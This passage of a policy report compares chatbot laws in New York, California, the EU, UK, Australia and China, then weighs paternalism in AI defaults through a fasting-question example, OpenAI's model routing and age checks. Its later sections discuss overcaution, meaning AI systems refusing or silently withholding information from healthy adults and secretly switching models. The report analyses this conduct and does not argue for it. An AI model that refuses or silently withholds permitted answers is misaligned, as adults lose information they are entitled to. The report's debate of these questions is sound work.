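- simulating companionship in other ways that the attorney general may specify
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- putting engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- producing sexually explicit material

One such reply meets the definition, which applies "at any point" in an interaction. An operator may offer these features only after checking that the user is not a minor, so an adult who skips the check gets the same chatbot as a child. Until state rules on age checks take effect, the operator may accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult.

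The law protects the fifteen-year-old from a chatbot that gives her a fasting target and promises to keep it secret. But it could prevent some careful answers. A good reply to her question might include asking how she has been feeling lately, and this may count as an unsolicited question about her emotions. And if she asked on Monday how to hide a missed dinner and on Tuesday how long she could go without food, the model would need Monday's conversation to detect the danger. The law bars it from using that information and makes no exception for safety. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warnings from one conversation to the next, could therefore be unlawful for minors in New York. The attorney general may be able to narrow these bans through regulations.

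*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports a related concern from Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. She said that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, if a pupil asks which of two essay openings is better and the model picks the second, a lawyer could call the answer either useful feedback or a personal opinion.

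The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Penalties this high give operators good reason to read the vague terms broadly.

### Business tools and the off-topic condition

New York exempts tools that provide customer service or information about a business's products, and tools that provide efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. Both kinds lose the exemption if they can respond on topics outside their purpose. New York also exempts systems that a business uses internally or for employee productivity, whatever topics they can respond on.

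Suppose a running-shoe shop puts a general assistant on its website and tells it, in a system message, to help customers with orders and sizes. A runner asks how long she can train without eating, and the assistant answers because the underlying model can discuss almost anything. The shop loses the exemption because its assistant, though deployed for customer service, can respond on other topics.

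A stricter system message might not solve the problem. The law's test is whether the assistant is "unable to respond", and a model instructed to decline can still answer. If customers sent 10,000 off-topic messages a year and the assistant declined 99% of them, it would still answer 100. The law does not specify whether that assistant would count as unable to respond.

The shop would not break the law just by losing the exemption, but it would then have to check its customers' ages or make sure that its assistant had none of the twelve features. Avoiding all twelve is harder than it sounds, since "Great choice!" could be flattery and "I'd go for the blue pair" could be a personal opinion. Remembering that a customer has a bad knee would mean using health information from an earlier session.

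The shop could instead add a filter that passes only questions about shoes to the model and gives a fixed reply to everything else. But on a strict reading of the condition, even giving a helpline number to a customer who mentions suicide is a response on another topic. I doubt a court would punish a shop for including the number, but a nervous shop might remove it anyway. The condition would work better if it expressly allowed safety messages.

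A coding assistant that will also discuss a break-up does not qualify for the second exemption, for the same reason as the shop. A model reached through bare API access does not qualify either, because nothing limits its topics. A programmer testing the model for her employer can probably rely on the third exemption. The law's definition of a user also excludes anyone acting as an operator, so the law does not protect a developer who is using her own product.

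The third exemption covers the tool the clinic gives its dietitians but not the app it gives its patients. It also covers an employer's chatbot that flatters a 17-year-old apprentice or discourages him from seeking help. This exemption is consistent with the untested assumption that workplaces have few vulnerable users.

California's exclusion depends on how people use a bot rather than on what it can discuss. SB 243 leaves out a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance, according to the text on LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that this wording is open to interpretation and could cover website assistants that seem harmless.

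The shoe shop has another defence in California, where SB 243 covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. An assistant that forgets each customer may fall outside that definition. General chatbots are less likely to be exempt, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what its maker intended. ZwillGen, a law firm, concludes that it probably covers most general-purpose models on the market.

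Definitions like these determine whether a company has any duties, so companies have a strong incentive to influence them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking state rules that would exempt some of their key products.

### California's risk assessments and audits

Some of SB 243's requirements apply to users of any age. An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

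In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he supported protecting children but not in a way that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He promised to work on another bill the following year, and Adam's Law followed.

The text of Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. They must document how they tested for physical, financial, psychological and other harms, and what they did about the risks they found. If they used only public benchmarks, they must justify that choice. An operator that lets children use its chatbot also needs a crisis protocol and a published child safety policy.

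For each child, the operator must switch off memory and push notifications by default, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. But chatbots for older teenagers can have memory on by default if the operator adds effective safeguards.

Some of the behaviour California bans resembles New York's list, but California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent it, so one bad reply does not necessarily break the law. California's bans are also worded more narrowly. For example, they cover praise that is disproportionate to the context rather than all flattery. The law's definition of memory also excludes information needed to keep a child safe, so a model in California could connect the fifteen-year-old's questions from Monday and Tuesday.

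California's penalties are lower too, at up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a flaw affected 100 children once each, the maximum in California would be $500,000 if the violation was negligent and $1.5 million if it was intentional, compared with $2.5 million in New York if a court counted one violation per child. But California also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, sue the operator.

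Independent audits begin by 2029 and recur every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. The delay spares small firms a large expense, but it also applies to many small companion apps, which may have more vulnerable users and less safety expertise than ChatGPT. Those apps must still carry out risk assessments, but no outsider will routinely check the assessments.

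Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that SB 243 gave users known to be minors three extra protections: a notice that they were talking to AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content. Adam's Law repeals these protections when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its replacements don't start until 1 July. As written, the law will leave California with fewer chatbot rules specifically for minors during those six months than it has now.

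### Checking ages or protecting everyone

Operators in both states can choose whether to check users' ages. A California operator that does not determine users' ages must treat all of them as children, and a New York operator must withhold the twelve features from anyone whose age it has not checked.

California's age checks rely mainly on the age signal from a phone's operating system or app store. Where there is no signal, as on many websites, Eichen and Leong say that operators must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would not accept a user's own statement of age. Until New York's rules take effect, the state requires operators to offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

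Applying the protections to every user avoids these checks but can burden adults heavily. In the earlier example, an age predictor wrongly restricted 45 of an app's 900 adults. Protecting everyone would restrict all 900, and California's default limits would cut each of them off after two hours a day. The operator could lift those limits only for users it actually knew were adults, so lifting them would require checking ages.

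The burden of these limits depends on the product. Almost no one wants to use a shoe shop's chatbot for two hours, so the shop could accept the limits and collect no identity documents. A homework app with mostly teenage users might do the same. A general assistant that people use all day for work would lose far more under the limits, so its operator will probably check ages.

The choice also affects adults who are vulnerable for reasons other than age. The 40-year-old man with the eating disorder benefits from New York's ban on facilitating disordered eating if an app protects everyone, but he loses that protection if the app verifies his age.

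Operators in California can also exclude children. Eichen and Leong say that such an operator only has to meet the age-check requirement and publish a description of how it complies. This option would suit Anthropic, which already restricts its own consumer apps to adults. It may also be the cheapest for a company with few teenage customers. If many companies excluded children, Adam's Law would move towards the outcome Newsom cited when he vetoed the earlier bill.

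Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Many other states impose duties only when an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This approach burdens adults less but gives companies an incentive to avoid finding out whether their users are minors.

### Australia and the UK

Codes that Australia's online safety regulator registered in September 2025 also require companion chatbots to keep sexual content and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from children. The highest-risk services must check users' ages. An answer to the fasting question could fall under these codes if it encouraged disordered eating, but a neutral explanation of short fasts probably would not.

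The UK's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, has no separate category for chatbots. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its content with one another, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. The Act therefore covers a service where people publish their own chatbot characters for others to use. A companion chatbot that only talks privately with one person, does not search the web and cannot generate pornography could fall outside the Act.

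That is an odd result if caution is meant to match the risk, because a lonely teenager may be most at risk in a private conversation with a companion chatbot. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media, where the danger came from other users. Ministers have since said they want to extend it to more chatbots.

### Illness, crisis and other vulnerabilities

Most of the duties in these laws depend on age, so they give little protection to the man with the eating disorder. SB 243's suicide protocol covers users of all ages, but it would not apply to a question about fasting unless he also mentioned suicide or self-harm. New York's chatbot law leaves in place an earlier law on AI companions, which has a similar protocol for all users.

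Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A serious, long-lasting eating disorder might count as a disability. The ban has no exemption for business tools, so it covers a bank's internal system as fully as a companion app.

But the ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that pressed a man in debt to take out expensive loans could meet that test. One that gave him a general answer about fasting probably would not, because the answer would not exploit a vulnerability. Article 5 therefore covers predatory products better than careless ones, and it imposes no duty to look for vulnerable users.

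China's draft rules would require providers of human-like AI services to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also require a special mode for minors, guardians' consent before minors use emotional companions, and extra protections for older people.

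These duties could cover the man with the eating disorder if his messages showed severe distress. But they would also make the provider monitor everyone else's emotional state, and inferring illness from text causes false alarms and privacy problems. Unlike an age check, which intrudes once, this monitoring would continue for as long as someone used the service. That may be one reason most American laws address only age and suicide.

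### Free speech and the limits of *Paxton*

American chatbot laws are also subject to the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the law must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling government interest. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass and requires a law to serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

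States defending age checks can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to see such material, that a state may require proof of age to keep it from them, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

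That reasoning fits New York's ban on sexually explicit replies to minors. It fits the bans on flattery and personal opinions much less well, because minors generally have a right to read both. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because children have free-speech rights. An age check on ChatGPT also restricts adults' access to help with essays, recipes and spreadsheets, almost none of which a state could keep from a child. *Paxton* therefore clearly supports age checks for erotic chatbots, but courts would have to extend it considerably to cover a general assistant.

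A state could argue that a chatbot's output is not speech, or that the law regulates a product's design rather than its words. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. The case settled before a higher court could consider the point. Even if software has no right to speak, users may have a right to receive what it produces. The design argument also looks weak for New York's law, because most of the "features" it bars are things a chatbot might say.

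The closest rulings so far concern social media, and several have gone against the states. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that banned platforms from using designs and features they knew could be harmful. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge thought the law prohibited too much protected speech. New York's feature bans could face the same objection. In February 2026 another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors on social media, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia’s social media time‑limit law for minors blocked* (2026). California's two-hour default looks similar, although a parent can change it.

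Both rulings were preliminary, and chatbot laws may do better in court. A companion chatbot generates its own output, unlike a social media feed, which mostly carries other people's speech. States can also point to deaths in which a chatbot's replies allegedly played a central part. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a company that challenges a whole law must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. New York's bans on encouraging suicide and on sexual material would help the state under that test. Its law also lets a court strike down one part and keep the rest, so a court could reject the ban on flattery but keep the ban on facilitating self-harm.

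NetChoice, a technology trade group, won the Arkansas and Virginia injunctions, and in November 2026 it sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act. The group says the Act violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The Act regulates personalised feeds and overnight alerts for children, and its rules take effect on 25 January 2027 (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). The chatbot law uses the Act's age-check methods but has its own standard for periods when the Act's rules are not in effect. It could therefore operate from 1 January and would probably keep its age checks even if NetChoice won.

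### Federal moves against state laws

Congress could pre-empt (override) the state laws whatever the courts decide. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that they were increasingly doing so. In his executive order, Trump asked for a national framework that would leave state child-safety laws in place.

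The White House later offered Congress a broader trade, Stan (2026) reported in June in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. It would support online safety laws and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Free speech groups objected. If the block had no exception for children, it could eliminate New York's twelve bans while the federal age check remained. Companies would then know which users were minors but might have fewer duties towards them.

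A bipartisan House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan instead proposed a three-year pause on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the targeted laws as those related to AI development. New York could argue that its law falls outside that category because it regulates how a finished product talks to children. California would have a harder time making that argument for its risk assessments, which companies must complete before releasing a new version of a model as a companion chatbot. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, so companies have to prepare for the state laws as they stand.

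## Paternalism objections and the replies to them

State laws and company rules withhold things from adults, either for their own good or because other users might be harmed. Philosophers call the first kind of restriction paternalism, and many think it is wrong to treat adults this way even when it works.

### What counts as paternalism

*Paternalism*, by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, starts from a principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, never just for their own good. He meant this for adults, so it would not stop a company from protecting the fifteen-year-old who asks how long she can go without food. It would also allow a careful answer to the wrestling coach, because his athletes bear the risk. But it would rule out interfering with the man with the eating disorder, since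 he endangers only himself.

A chatbot that leaves out a number isn't forcing anyone to do anything, however. Dworkin's later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is wide enough to cover this case. One person acts paternalistically towards another by interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because of a belief that this will benefit them. All three conditions are debatable for the fasting question:

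- **Interference.** Dworkin counts withholding information as interference if the person has a right to it. The man can look the figure up elsewhere, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot owes it to him. But OpenAI's honesty rules give him reason to expect that the model will at least mention the omission.
- **Consent.** If he told the model last week never to give him numbers, he consented then. Whether that consent still counts when he asks for a number today is harder to say.
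- **Motive.** In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company that withheld the figure only to avoid a lawsuit would not be acting paternalistically. It would be restricting him for its own sake, which is arguably worse.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. In Mill's example, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge and you can't warn them. A soft paternalist would let you hold them back until you know whether they understand the danger, but if they do and still want to cross, you must let them. A hard paternalist thinks you may sometimes stop them anyway. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the soft view as holding that restricting an action can be justified only if the person did not choose it in a substantially voluntary way.

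Warning a user about fasting, or asking why they want to know, is soft paternalism at most. If a healthy adult reads the warning and still wants the figure, a soft paternalist would provide it, while a hard paternalist might refuse. The fifteen-year-old is an easier case, because few people think a child's choice to starve deserves the same respect as an adult's. The man with the eating disorder is the difficult case, because he knows the dangers better than most people do, but his choice may be a symptom of his illness.

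A chatbot also can't physically hold a user back, as a bystander could hold back the man at the bridge, while it finds out whether the user knows the danger. It has only one message to work with, and the user may answer its question untruthfully or close the app.

### Losing information because others are vulnerable

In the earlier example, 10,000 people on a consumer app asked about fasting, and 200 were vulnerable. Giving everyone the careful answer protects those 200 but withholds a figure from the other 9,800. Dworkin calls a restriction "impure" paternalism when it falls on more people than it protects. A healthy adult could reasonably ask why a stranger's illness should limit what she can read.

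One reply is asymmetric paternalism, the idea of helping people who make mistakes while burdening everyone else very little. Camerer and colleagues apply it to retirement savings, consumer protection and family law. Typical examples are better disclosure and defaults that people can override, according to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias. A warning about fasting easily meets this standard, as does a reply that leaves out the fasting hours but offers to give them, since a healthy adult loses only a few seconds. A refusal probably doesn't, because it burdens the healthy adult as much as anyone.

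The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draw a similar line with the "nudge", which changes what people are likely to choose without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level and cake on a lower shelf is nudging its customers. A model that leaves out the figure but says it will provide it on request does much the same. If the model leaves the figure out silently, it goes beyond a nudge, because it removes the option and hides that it existed.

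This reply works less well for the man with the eating disorder. Camerer and colleagues had in mind people who make mistakes, such as saving less than they meant to, but he may want exactly what he is asking for. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own point of view, including that of their ideal self, from judgements that are mistaken by a wholly external standard. If the man has spent two years trying to recover, a fasting target defeats his own aim and withholding it applies his standard, whereas withholding it out of disapproval of thinness applies the company's.

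Another objection concerns who decides that the burden is small. Overcoming Bias accepts that a government run by angels should sometimes be paternalistic, but criticizes Camerer and colleagues for saying too little about real governments. Companies have flawed incentives too. One death can bring a lawsuit and weeks of bad publicity, while 9,800 slightly annoyed adults bring neither, so a company has reason to be too paternalistic about alarming questions, such as those about fasting. It also earns money when people keep talking, so it has reason to be too lax about a companion that flatters a lonely user for three hours.

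Wright and Ginsburg, in *Behavioral Law and Economics*, object to even the mildest regulation of this kind on grounds of liberty. They are criticizing government, and a user can stop using a chatbot more easily than a citizen can leave a country. This difference matters less if every large AI company adopts the same default, or if the law requires it.

### Being judged vulnerable

Even if the careful answer helps, a Kantian could object that overriding an adult's decision for her own benefit fails to respect her as someone who can reason for herself. And if being respected is itself part of a good life, the company can't show that she is better off just by pointing to her health. For example, a healthy woman who asks about fasting and gets a gentle question about her relationship with food may conclude that the company doesn't trust her with a direct answer.

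How insulting caution is depends on how the company applies it. A company that sets a careful default for everyone on an app isn't judging anyone in particular, but one that changes a reply because a classifier flagged the user is judging that user, and the classifier may be wrong. With the careful default, 9,800 healthy adults miss the figure. If a classifier instead flagged 1% of them by mistake, only 98 would miss it, but those 98 might realise that the app had treated them as ill.

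One reply is that protecting someone need not express a low opinion of them. A doctor owes a patient extra care because the patient relies on her, even if the patient is cleverer than she is. By the same reasoning, a company that encourages people to confide in its chatbot every night owes them more care than a website's publisher owes someone who reads one page. The company also owes more to a companion app's users than to a programmer who is testing the model through the bare API and does not rely on its answers.

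I find this persuasive as a reason to take care, but it doesn't settle who should make the final decision. Patients depend on doctors and can still refuse treatment. A company may also have created the dependence by making its chatbot warm, always available and able to remember. If so, it has a duty to help people become less dependent, such as by encouraging other relationships, and it can't treat their reliance as permission to make more decisions for them.

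### Illness, crisis and the right to decide

Being ill doesn't remove an adult's right to decide. Doctors assess capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, by checking whether the patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law in England and Wales presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that they lack it. Someone with severe depression may be able to decide about a pension but not about whether to stay alive.

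Eating disorders show how hard it can be to assess someone's capacity to make a decision. A patient may explain the dangers of starvation accurately and still be unable to give them any weight when deciding whether to eat. Doctors can disagree about such a patient's capacity after an hour's interview, so a chatbot can't determine it from one question about fasting.

A suicidal crisis differs in that it often passes, so even a short delay can save a life. Dworkin describes a contractualist argument that people, knowing they can become depressed, would all agree in advance to brief interventions against suicide, at least to find out whether they were ill and to try to treat them. This justifies a delay and an attempt to help, but not treating someone as incapable for months because of one message. That is a reason for companies to let any record of a crisis expire.

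The right to decide is also a reason to demand stronger evidence before telling a relative than before leaving out a figure. Telling a relative takes a decision about the man's private life away from him, unless he agreed beforehand.

Caution can also cut people off from help. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), some ChatGPT users described OpenAI's GPT-4o model as a companion, a substitute for a therapist and a source of emotional support. If someone who has nobody else mentions suicide and gets only a helpline number, they lose the only conversation they were willing to have. Respecting their right to decide and keeping them safe both favour a model that keeps talking and listening, and withholds only the dangerous details.

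### Frankness for some and caution for others

If programmers using the bare API get plain answers and members of the public get careful ones, frank information goes to people with technical skills or professional jobs, and the people with the least access to experts get the most guarded replies. Some of them told Claude that they were asking an AI because they could not afford a professional.

Giving the dietitian a fuller answer is fairly easy to defend. Her training and her duty to the patient make the information less likely to do harm, and nobody else loses anything if she gets it.

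Giving the programmer the figure is harder to defend, because she may know no more about fasting than anyone on the consumer app. She gets it because few people in her group are vulnerable, but a shop assistant on the consumer app may be just as healthy and sensible.

A company can reply that it treats surfaces differently, not people, since the programmer also gets the careful answer when she opens the app on her phone. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because she can go back to the API, while the shop assistant may not know it exists.

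Access to particular models shows the same imbalance. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Four days later, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's but still listed a fixed version from November 2024. Developers could keep using a version of the model after ordinary users had lost it, though not the one those users knew best.

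Differences in caution between surfaces are easier to accept if ordinary adults have a simple way to get the plain answer. Some information should be the same everywhere, including the signs that a fast has become dangerous and the need for medical help when starting to eat again after a long one. Knowing these things protects vulnerable people as much as anyone, so there is no reason to leave them out on any surface.

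### Treating adults like adults

OpenAI's main public answer to the charge of paternalism is its motto about treating adult users like adults. Altman explained it as extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". This resembles Mill's harm principle, except that it doesn't specify harm to others. If "harm" includes harm to the user, the motto allows a great deal of paternalism. Altman's own examples are only partly paternalistic. An adult can have a flirtatious chat or get help with a story about suicide, but by default the model won't give instructions for suicide, even though those would mainly endanger the person asking.

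The October 2026 Model Spec is more precise. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI now wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI warns against paternalism, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, it also warns of the opposite failure, in which a model follows instructions only literally or optimises for immediate approval. Mowshowitz sums up the resulting policy as warning people when they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. This is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism, and in Ben-Moshe's terms it means judging people by their own standards.

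These instructions are for the model, though. Before the model writes anything, a classifier or a router that chooses which model will reply can also decide privately what someone needs. The warning would cover most of what adults have complained about only if OpenAI applied the same principle to those systems.

The plan for erotic conversations tested the motto on a feature that many adults wanted. Altman cited the motto when announcing the plan, and OpenAI had several reasons for shelving it five months later, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's models had learned to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Some investors thought the feature had too little upside to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.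 Dworkin's definition helps to sort these reasons:

| Reason | Whom it protects | Paternalistic towards adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults might form unhealthy attachments | Adults who use the feature | Yes |
| Minors might get in | Minors | Only in the impure sense, since adults lose the feature to protect others |
| Models produced illegal scenarios | Mainly others and OpenAI | No |
| The risk to OpenAI's reputation outweighed the profit | OpenAI and its investors | No |

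So the decision was less paternalistic than its critics or supporters might assume. Only the first reason overrides adults' judgement about their own lives, and the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which amounts to admitting that it didn't know. Pausing a new feature to find out fits the bridge example quite well, if the research happens and the pause doesn't become permanent.

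### Adults who were switched to another model

Adults' protests about ChatGPT in 2025 had two causes that are easy to confuse. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported on the reaction to the new system. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. In September, OpenAI began switching some conversations to other models for safety reasons, even when the user had picked GPT-4o.

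*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the August protest using 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some users objected to losing the choice itself. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

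Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about rights. The data can't establish this, because the study found that language about lost choice was associated with language about rights, and someone who thinks in terms of rights would probably describe any change that way. The posts also came from only 381 accounts. They are good evidence of what angered committed users but not of how many users were angry.

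The September switching is closer to this report's subject. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI first presented it as a safeguard for acute distress, but that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later described it as applying to sensitive and emotional topics in general. A soft paternalist could accept the narrower version, because acute distress is a reason to doubt that someone is choosing freely. That reason does not extend to every emotional topic, since grief over a parent's death, for example, is not a sign of impaired judgement.

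Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying customers complained that the switches were hard to notice and could not be turned off. Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, and that OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve them.

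OpenAI had a reasonable case for switching models, since the newer ones handled distress better in its own tests. But users had to ask which model was answering. A one-line notice would have kept the benefit of switching and removed the complaint about secrecy. The argument about choice would have remained, but OpenAI was in a better position to win that one.

The protests continued after that. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people's reasons included the value they had built up through long use, doubts about the replacement, and objections to how OpenAI had made its decisions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* disputes the protesters' claim that later models had lost empathy, and suggests understanding the movement as grief over a lost attachment rather than as a rational assessment of what the new models could do.

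Both may be partly right, since Lai found posts about work as well as posts about companionship. But dismissing a complaint as a symptom of attachment is risky. If a company takes attachment as proof that users need protecting, and takes their objections as proof of attachment, no user can show that the company is wrong.

### Too strict and too lax

Civil-liberties groups mainly object to the checks that separate adults from children. US free speech groups opposed the White House's offer to support federal age verification, and Electronic Frontiers Australia disputed favourable claims about the technology. Even an accurate check deters some adults, who will ask about debt, sexuality or an abusive partner only if nobody can connect the question to their name. A woman who shares a laptop with a man she fears may be unwilling to hand over a selfie and a passport, in which case she would get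 only the answers meant for teenagers, or no answers at all.

Altman partly shares this concern. He compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or a lawyer and wants the law to protect them similarly. But the comparison also supports identity checks, because doctors usually know who their patients are, and confidentiality makes that acceptable. An age check would be less threatening if AI conversations had the same legal protection, but Altman was asking adults for identity documents while still lobbying for that protection.

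Child-safety groups think the companies' defaults are too lax. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The journalist Mike Elgan extends the complaint to adults (2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). He argues that by launching a teenage version, OpenAI admitted it knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to do so for everyone else, because the harmful features are profitable.

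The launch doesn't prove that, because a product can be reasonable for adults and unsuitable for a 13-year-old, as wine is. But Elgan has a point about some of the differences. An adult might well want the rule against suggesting that ChatGPT is conscious or has feelings, and applying it to adults wouldn't deprive them of any information.

These two groups of critics disagree less than it seems. Civil-liberties groups object most to identification requirements and lost access to information, while Common Sense Media objects most to dangerous replies and features that keep children talking. A company could address many of both groups' concerns by making the version that requires no identification safer in ways that adults would hardly notice.

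### What could make caution more acceptable

The easiest remedy is to tell people about a restriction. Publishing the general rules helps, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework. But users can't learn from a public document that a rule has just changed the answer they received. With a notice in the reply, the assistant can say so and name what is missing without suggesting that the user is ill. The notice would also show a user with an eating disorder what to look for elsewhere, but he was already looking for it, so the added risk is probably small.

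The next step is to let adults choose the plain answer. Suppose the app offers the figure to anyone who confirms that they are an adult with no history of eating disorders. In the earlier example, the 9,800 healthy users each lost 1 unit from the careful answer. If those who lose most accept the offer, they might recover 8,000 of those 9,800 units. But each vulnerable user who accepts it suffers 200 units of harm. The offer does more good than harm only if fewer than 40 of the 200 vulnerable users, or one in five, accept it. For a fasting target, so low a rate seems optimistic. The same kind of offer would easily be worth making for flirtation or blunt criticism of a short story, where a mistake does much less damage.

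Users can also choose more caution. In a good week, the man could switch on a setting that keeps numbers about food out of the answers he gets. An account setting that takes three days to switch off would outlast a bad evening, whereas an instruction in the chat would fail when he needed it, because his latest request takes priority. Since he chose the restriction and can undo it, even a strict opponent of paternalism should have little to object to. The setting doesn't help people who don't expect to relapse or won't admit that they might.

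Appeals suit judgements about age better than judgements about distress. An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager can prove his age, but no document proves that someone isn't in distress, and asking a user to argue that he is well would be humiliating. When ChatGPT switches a user to another model because he seems distressed, a button that repeats the answer with the model he chose would be better than a formal appeal, though perhaps it should be unavailable when a message describes an immediate danger. Counting how often people pressed the button would also give OpenAI some evidence of how often switching was a mistake, though people in real distress would press it too.

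Improving the careful answer for everybody avoids most of these difficulties, because a company doesn't have to identify anyone. A full explanation of short fasts that leaves out only the figure serves a healthy adult nearly as well as one that includes it. The programmer and the shop assistant can read the same text, and neither has to prove anything to get it.

People still disagree about what makes a default better. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o valued a warmth that OpenAI associated with unhealthy reliance, and making every model cooler would have protected some of them by taking away what they liked most. A better default reduces the need for choice but doesn't remove it. A company should let adults choose when they want different things and a mistake would do little harm. If an answer could include a number that someone might use as a target for starving themselves, the company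 has a good case for leaving the number out and making the rest of the answer as useful as it can.
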